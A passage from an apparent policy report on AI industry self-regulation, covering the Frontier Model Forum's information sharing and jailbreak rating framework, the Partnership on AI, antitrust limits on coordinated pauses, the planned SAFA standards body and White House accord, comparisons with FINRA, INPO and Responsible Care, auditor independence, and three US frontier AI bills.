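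The fourth step should stop a company from using a rival's warning about a new capability to develop its next product. But the full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce that limit.

Governments do not receive the information that members share through the Forum. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. A government may therefore hear about a flaw from the company that found it without learning whether the other five companies' models share it. Civil society groups and independent researchers see only what the Forum or its members choose to release. The Forum plans to extend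 its own channel first to other frontier AI companies.

### No named case of a member changing course

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. In May it said that sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

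Neither account names a company, a flaw or a fix, and no member seems to have publicly credited the agreement with a particular change. This may well be because the companies value confidentiality rather than because nothing happened. Outsiders can read more about the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, including what was wrong and how quickly OpenAI says it fixed them.

The most specific example concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary for companies that buy AI, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to distill their models. They have a safety reason to do this, because distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. But they also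 lose money when a competitor copies their models, so they would have a reason to cooperate even if they did not care about safety. It would be more telling if a company delayed or restricted a profitable model because a rival had warned it of a danger, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

The Forum's newest product is easier to judge because it is public. In November 2026 it released a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the method to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. A rating combines how much ability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. One working jailbreak may produce a textbook explanation while another produces a usable attack. A common scale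 would help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and a government could use it to decide which ones companies must report.

The Forum's jailbreak ratings could become a boundary object if people outside its member companies trust them. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Anyone may comment until 21 December 2026, but the Forum will review the comments with its members (Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

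### The Partnership on AI and its mixed board

Large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind supplied the first grants and took seats on the board, alongside six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy. The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits.

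The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes two further protections. The main corporate contributions go toward general costs, so a company cannot pay for a particular study, and directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide a project's conclusions. The board must also approve every new partner.

The Partnership mostly produces guidance. Its best-known work includes a framework of responsible practices for AI-generated images, sound and video. Eighteen organizations that support the framework, including Google and Code for Africa, have submitted case studies. The case studies are self-reported, but they link a named organization to a described practice. The Partnership has also opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial and examined how developers document the effects of their models after release.

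### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership around 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for AI's harms to human rights. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. The members also disagreed too much for their joint work to be useful to Access Now, which was campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. Access Now accepted that the Partnership could not adopt that position.

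Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, gave its reply in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. Lyons said that changing an industry's practices takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years, but that taking part had already led companies to make some "incremental choices." Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake detection challenge, but would not name the companies involved in some of the other work. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership was not always in the best position to take a stand and could instead help its members argue from good evidence.

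Both sides had a point. Two years is a short time, and a body that includes both companies selling a technology and groups trying to ban it can hardly endorse a ban. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), another member, had backed bans on it. The Partnership published an educational resource on the technology, which may have informed the debate but could not settle it, much as a common signal could not settle whether websites should track people. The two companies had paused sales to US police that June, but this was during mass protests, and Lyons did not attribute the pause to the Partnership's work.

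Access Now may not have been the only rights group to leave. VentureBeat also listed Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members in 2020. The Partnership on AI's annual report for 2025 doesn't include any of the three among its partners or explain their absence. It still lists the ACLU and Article 19, which campaigns for free expression.

### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

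In 2025, companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy 47%. In May 2026, the Partnership received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI (2026)). That year, Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, succeeded an Apple executive as chair of the board.

The Partnership on AI's partners now include several UN agencies and one government testing body, the Korea AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also belong, but Anthropic is not listed. Most of the Partnership's work in 2025 concerned inclusion, how ordinary businesses use AI, and AI's effects on workers and the media. It also took part in shaping Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, but its influence is hard to isolate because so many others took part. The Partnership seems better placed to bring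 in people affected by AI than to coordinate frontier developers on severe risks.

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Suppose Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Each can fix its own model and go on competing, and customers get safer products. If they instead agreed on prices, or agreed to hold back their next models until March, customers would lose some of the benefit of competition.

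Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without considering the justification. Sharing hazard data is much safer, although it can still raise antitrust problems if it reveals a rival's prices or release plans.

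Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these rules to a proposal from Anthropic. The company had written that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that the legal danger depends on how a pause works:

- If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that the others will stop.
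- If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests the models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- If the companies formally promise one another to pause, a court might treat the promise as an illegal limit on output.

Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

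Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any sale. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

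It is less clear how much the law holds back ordinary safety work. An article in Just Security, based partly on off-the-record comments from developers' employees, argues that the law is too uncertain for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting them. The Forum's agreement shows that narrow sharing is possible under current law, at least for companies that can afford a year of legal work.

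### Proposals for a safe harbor

The simplest proposal is for officials to explain what they consider lawful. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include a safe harbor (a defined area of legal protection) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidance would reassure companies but would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

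Congress could go further by changing the law. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), suggests copying a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Representative Latta, a Republican, offered a similar amendment in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, followed with a bill in July (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

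The Senate bill would protect companies that share information about defined AI security risks or agree to delay or limit a release because of them. According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a coordinated delay, describing the risk and the scope of the delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for security. These conditions would make it harder for companies to disguise ordinary collusion as a safety measure.

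The Office of Senator Banks (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against China and other foreign threats, including model theft and distillation. A pause to give society more time to adjust to AI might not qualify under it. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. However, he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

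### How the two bodies measure up to Guston's criteria

| Guston's criterion | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people create and use boundary objects | Yes, such as the virology test and the jailbreak ratings | Yes, such as the framework for AI-generated media |
| Involves people from each side, with professionals to mediate | No; outside experts advise, but only companies belong | Yes for companies and civil society, but few government bodies |
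| Is accountable to each side | No; six companies pay for it and control its board | On paper to companies and nonprofits, but not to governments |

Although the Frontier Model Forum produces usable outputs, it is not a boundary organization because it fails the second and third criteria. It mediates between rivals on the same side. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), so SAFA could have the same weakness.

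The Partnership on AI comes much closer, but in practice it also fails the third criterion. Nonprofit directors hold half the board seats, but the Partnership cannot make a company do anything. When Access Now left, the companies lost neither money nor permission to sell a product, whereas the Partnership would lose about half of its income if the companies left. At the Health Effects Institute, the car makers and the regulator can each do that kind of damage by leaving, so neither can be ignored. Foundations could in principle fill the regulator's role in the Partnership, since they supply nearly as much money as the companies, but they answer to their own boards and not to the people AI affects.

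### Candor behind closed doors

The Frontier Model Forum could reply that it would learn less if it let outsiders in. A company that finds a serious flaw in its model may tell five competitors who probably have the same problem, but it will hesitate if a regulator can fine it or a campaigner can publish the details. In its May 2026 paper, the Forum warns that sharing declines quickly when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from legally required incident reports, so that describing a near miss to colleagues does not automatically create a duty to report it.

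This is a good argument for a confidential channel, and security researchers also keep many flaws secret until someone has fixed them. But it does not justify keeping everything else secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether members share their worst findings or only those that do them no harm. They also cannot check whether a warned company acts, or whether all six have agreed that some danger is tolerable. A regulator could be unaware of a problem known to every major developer.

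US aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before it publishes a selection of the reports. The Forum would find it harder to keep a company anonymous because it has only six members and an expert might recognize a model from its flaw. It could still publish the text of the agreement and yearly figures for how many warnings members sent in each category, how many led to a fix, and how long the fixes took. An auditor whom the companies did not choose could check those figures against the confidential records.

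## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord

The Frontier Model Forum lets companies warn one another about dangers, but it cannot inspect its members or punish them. Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which might do both. On 29 September 2026, five days after details of the plan became public, the same three companies joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a short safety accord at the White House.

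SAFA would be a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes rules for its own members and may inspect and punish them. In the United States, a government regulator oversees some such bodies but not others. Brokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have tried self-regulation, and their experience suggests that its success depends in large part on having that regulator.

### How three rivals came to plan SAFA

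The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but Stan recounts that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead without the government, hoping to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

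So the companies do not seem to have started out trying to avoid a regulator, and they had reasons to want one. A regulator could stop rivals from getting ahead by skipping safety tests. A company may also prefer rules it helped write to rules Congress writes after a disaster. The companies could have both motives, and outsiders cannot tell from the plan which is stronger.

### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

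According to news reports, SAFA would set standards for how developers test models before release and how they report safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

Common incident reports might be useful soonest. Developers now describe incidents in their own terms, so it is hard to know whether one company has more incidents or just reports them more openly. Certifying auditors would give SAFA the most power, but it is also the most awkward of the three jobs because the companies would run the body that decides who is fit to check them.

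The plan does not specify what SAFA could do to a member that released a model without the required tests. SAFA could expel the company, but expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

It is also unclear which companies would join. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI build or sell advanced models, and a testing standard that only three companies follow would put those three at a disadvantage. The leading Chinese developers are even less likely to accept rules from a body run by their American competitors. Any agreement among rivals about when to release products would also have to comply with competition law.

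SAFA's testing standards could duplicate the work of government institutes too. The US testing center, CAISI, already drafts guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help establish practices that could later become formal standards, but states that the institute does not want to impose requirements. It would be sensible for the government institutes to design the tests, since they have access to classified information about threats, and for SAFA to make its members run them, but nobody appears to have agreed to this.

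By late September, the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, published a charter or named any further members.

### The White House accord

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It contains no penalty for a company that breaks it, but refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

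The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set of deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The deadlines suggest that the four layers are an internal safety team, an outside auditor, technical controls and a committee of independent board members. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

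- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Public deadlines have some value even without penalties, since reporters will ask in January which companies have an auditor. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The commitments do not specify when the auditor must finish, what qualifications it needs, which models and records it can see, or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. The January standards are also internal, so an auditor might only check a developer against rules the developer wrote.

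SAFA could fill some of these gaps by giving all six companies the same standards and a list of qualified auditors. But unless SAFA launches before the end of December, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it has certified any.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the brokers' self-regulatory organization that SAFA's founders based their plan on.

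### FINRA and the commission above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it through fees, but board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside.

FINRA's power comes mostly from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels can therefore no longer do that business. The law also limits this power through the SEC, which must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals from the firms and people FINRA punishes, and can inspect and punish FINRA itself.

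This supervision has mattered when the industry's body was lenient with its members. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used the odd eighths. This held the gap between the buying and selling prices, which the dealers kept, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The association had done little about it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association and made it spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement.

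Christie and Schultz could discover the pattern because researchers had access to the price quotes. Researchers cannot see most of an AI developer's test results, so outsiders would find it much harder to notice if SAFA were lenient with its members. If they did notice, there would be no equivalent of the SEC for them to complain to.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, a self-regulatory organization with legal backing, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own. If Congress made SAFA membership compulsory, it would therefore probably have to put SAFA under the oversight of a public agency.

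FINRA is not a perfect model even with the SEC in place. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for decades while both organizations examined his firm. They missed it partly because FINRA's authority covered his brokerage but not his investment advice business, where the fraud took place. SAFA could have a similar gap if it set standards for models that developers release but not for those they use only internally.

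### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to INPO.

INPO works mainly through peer inspection. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watches the crews work and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives hear one another's at an annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees thought that embarrassment in front of peers was a large part of INPO's influence.

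Poor grades also raise a plant's insurance costs, because the operators jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and charges more for badly rated plants. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires each operator to help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant, up to well over $100 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial reason to want the others' plants inspected properly.

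The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant, backs INPO. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO knew about the bad management there before the public did, but Rees recounts that its criticism had little effect for years. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top two executives soon left.

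A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can separate the two effects. Both organizations have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

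Like nuclear operators, AI companies would probably all face public demands for strict rules if one of them caused a catastrophe. But when INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win business. An Anthropic engineer inspecting a new OpenAI model would learn a lot that could help Anthropic compete. SAFA would therefore need inspectors who work for none of the developers, or strict limits on what visiting engineers could see. AI developers also have no shared insurer and no duty to pay for one another's accidents. A smaller accident at one company could help its rivals by sending them its customers.

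### Responsible Care and its members' emissions

The US chemical industry adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. To belong to the industry's main trade association, companies had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. But they assessed their own progress, and the program did not require outside checks. When researchers began studying the results in the 1990s, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

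The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that US factories report releasing. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and industry would normally produce, then scored each company by how far its plants were above or below that level. Their data covered about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could compare members with non-members before and after the program began.

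King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the program. They found no evidence that the program sped up its members' progress, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

Companies choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to account for this in a later study covering 1988 to 2001 and got a worse result for the program. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have if the companies had not joined.

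The same two economists found, however, that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. The program may have failed on pollution but succeeded on accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from emissions. SAFA might work the same way. Its members would have good reason to follow a standard on protecting models from theft, since a stolen model is a direct loss. They would have less reason to follow one that slowed the profitable release of a model that might help strangers attack someone else.

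| | Who checks members | What a failing member risks | Public regulator above or behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, or expulsion from the business | Yes, the SEC |
| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other companies | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs | Yes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members themselves | Little | None supervising the program, although environmental law applied to every plant |
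| SAFA as planned | Probably auditors that it certifies | Not decided | None |

The chemical industry's association later began requiring outside certification. SAFA would have this from the start if its members had to use certified auditors, but because it lacks a regulator, it is closer to Responsible Care than to the FINRA model its founders chose.

### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

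An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. It may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh, and a company that expects a harsh report can look for a more lenient auditor. The auditor may also hope to sell the company other services. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the following year, after it was found to have hidden large debts in its accounts.

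The pressure could be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An accounting firm has many, but a firm that specializes in auditing frontier developers might have only two or three, and losing one could put it out of business.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests both how bad the problem can get and how to reduce it. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a sample of 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

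1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

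The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, and repeating a measurement is much easier for a smokestack than for an AI model. But the first two changes would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and someone other than the developers could assign the auditors. The White House accord includes neither change, since each company hires its own auditor.

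US lawmakers chose a different remedy after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors, but it created a public board to inspect the auditors, restricted the other services they could sell to the same client, and gave independent directors the power to hire them. The accord's board committee could play a role similar to those directors' if the companies let it choose the auditor, but so far they have promised only that it will aim to meet and review compliance.

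### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

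| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Before a release | Models must meet government safety standards | The developer needs a license for the model | No binding federal safety standards |

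An independent verification organization is a private body that assesses a developer's models or safety practices. The full July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how lawmakers might keep such a body honest. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan has since revised the bill and announced an updated summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so some details may have changed.

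The July text has two levels of checking. A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own published safety plan. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and take nothing away. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

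A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organization. The organization would assess whether the developer's plan is good enough, which is harder than checking whether the developer follows it. A new Commerce Department official would license the organization only after finding it independent of the AI industry. The official would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified lacked adequate protection, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, initially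 for up to 45 days.

This arrangement would make the verifier answerable to both the developer, which can take its money elsewhere, and the government, which can revoke its license. A verifier that judges a client too favorably would therefore risk losing all its business. That threat should do much to deter deliberate leniency. It would do less to counter the ordinary wish to keep a client happy, because the developer still chooses its verifier and a model that is slightly too dangerous may never cause a visible disaster.

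The July text would also require the verifier to make a political judgment. It defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company, paid by the client whose model it assesses, would therefore decide how much public benefit justifies a small chance of mass deaths. Congress or the Commerce Department could instead set the acceptable level of risk and leave verifiers to measure whether a model meets it.

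The SAFE AI Act avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators, whom Representative Maloy called "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. If the bill passed, developers would want insurance against such claims, and their insurers might demand inspections, much as the nuclear insurer does.

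Government evaluators have a different weakness because they answer to an administration that reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI is also small, and supporters of private verifiers doubt that more money alone would solve the problem. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft of Trahan's bill, argues that adequate tests do not exist yet and that researchers have to develop them quickly. Competing verifiers might invent better tests than one government office, but they might also compete to offer the easiest tests, so someone would have to compare their methods.

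Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would give the government the most direct control over releases, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model instead of waiting to see whether the government objects. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

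Anthropic's own draft bill is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no license, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The government would know who the evaluators are, but they would have less to fear from doing a bad job than if they needed a license.

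None of the three bills will have any effect soon. The current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the act's biggest problem.

### The case for starting without a law

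The best argument for SAFA is that it could start now. Developers are releasing stronger models every few months, and their engineers understand the models better than most officials do. If SAFA wrote a good testing standard in 2027, Congress could later make it compulsory instead of starting from nothing. INPO also began as a private initiative, although a regulator backed it from the start.

Critics doubt that voluntary rules will hold when they become expensive. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Representative Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Schiff points to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves and, in his view, failed. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop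 dangerous development among the gaps that Parliament should consider.

Self-regulation could also delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly fears that Anthropic's draft bill could forestall stronger rules. The companies can answer that they first asked for a SAFA with federal oversight and that Anthropic is lobbying for a law, though a weaker one than its critics want. This answer would be more convincing if they committed SAFA, in its charter, to submit to a public regulator as soon as Congress creates one.

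### Could SAFA shut out open models?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. Some of their competitors publish open models, which anyone can download and run. If the three companies wrote a standard that suited their way of working, and large customers or governments then required SAFA's approval, those competitors could lose access to much of the market.

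They might do this unintentionally. A rule that developers must monitor how people use a model, or withdraw it after an incident, is reasonable for a company that controls access. But the developer of an open model cannot comply, because it cannot see what people do with their copies or take those copies back. Expensive audits would also burden a university or a small company more than Google.

Established companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, US makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies' efforts to influence the code were not exempt from antitrust law.

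But some rules that burden open models may be justified. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they download, and a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability cannot recall the model. The Commons committee also warns that open models create risks of their own. A SAFA standard that was equally easy for everyone to meet would probably be too weak for open models.

SAFA could reduce the danger by basing its requirements on what a model can do and what protection remains once people have it. A weak open model would then face few rules, while a very capable one would face strict tests before release. SAFA could also charge small developers less, publish its reasons for each requirement, and let people who build open models vote on the standards. Letting them vote would also test the founders' intentions, since it would give competitors some control over rules that the three companies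 now plan to write themselves.

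## Why boundary organizations fail

Coordination can fail for several reasons, and failed self-regulation is only one of them. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment even though its reports were balanced, the Do Not Track group produced a signal that few websites obeyed, and chemical companies joined Responsible Care without polluting less. Comparative research ought to show which reasons matter most, but there is less of it than the popularity of the term "boundary organization" suggests, and hardly any of it deals with rivals who gain by breaking an agreement.

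### One program, six kinds of boundary work

One of the broadest comparisons, *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), studies Alternatives to Slash and Burn, a CGIAR partnership that tries to raise rural incomes in the humid tropics without causing more deforestation. The partnership had worked since 1994 at ten sites in the Amazon, the Congo Basin, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia. The researchers reanalyzed data from their earlier accounts of the program, did new field work in Indonesia and held two workshops.

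Earlier evidence, mostly from single cases in Europe and North America, suggested that boundary work succeeds under conditions close to Guston's three criteria: participation, accountability and shared boundary objects. Clark and colleagues examined whether this also held in poorer countries. They found that all three mattered, but the right arrangements depended on what people wanted the knowledge for and whether they saw it as coming from one source or several.

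| Use of the knowledge | One authoritative source | Several sources that may conflict |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Deciding which new claims to accept as established | Combining the work of different disciplines |
| A decision by one user, such as a farmer or minister | Expert advice | Research in which the users take part |
| Bargaining among several users | Assessment | Political bargaining |

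The demands grow toward the bottom of the table. Researchers who only want to understand something mainly have to judge whether a claim is credible. A farmer deciding what to plant also needs the advice to be salient. When several parties bargain over the same land, they must also accept the process as legitimate.

Sumberjaya, a coffee-growing area in Sumatra, had a dispute of this last kind. The Indonesian government had evicted farmers from hillsides it classed as protected forest because it believed coffee growing caused erosion. Agroforestry researchers found that mature coffee gardens with a mix of trees protected the soil much better than officials had assumed. This helped farmers negotiate permits that let them stay if they looked after the land. A report on erosion would probably not have been enough unless both the farmers and the forestry officials trusted the people who brought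 it.

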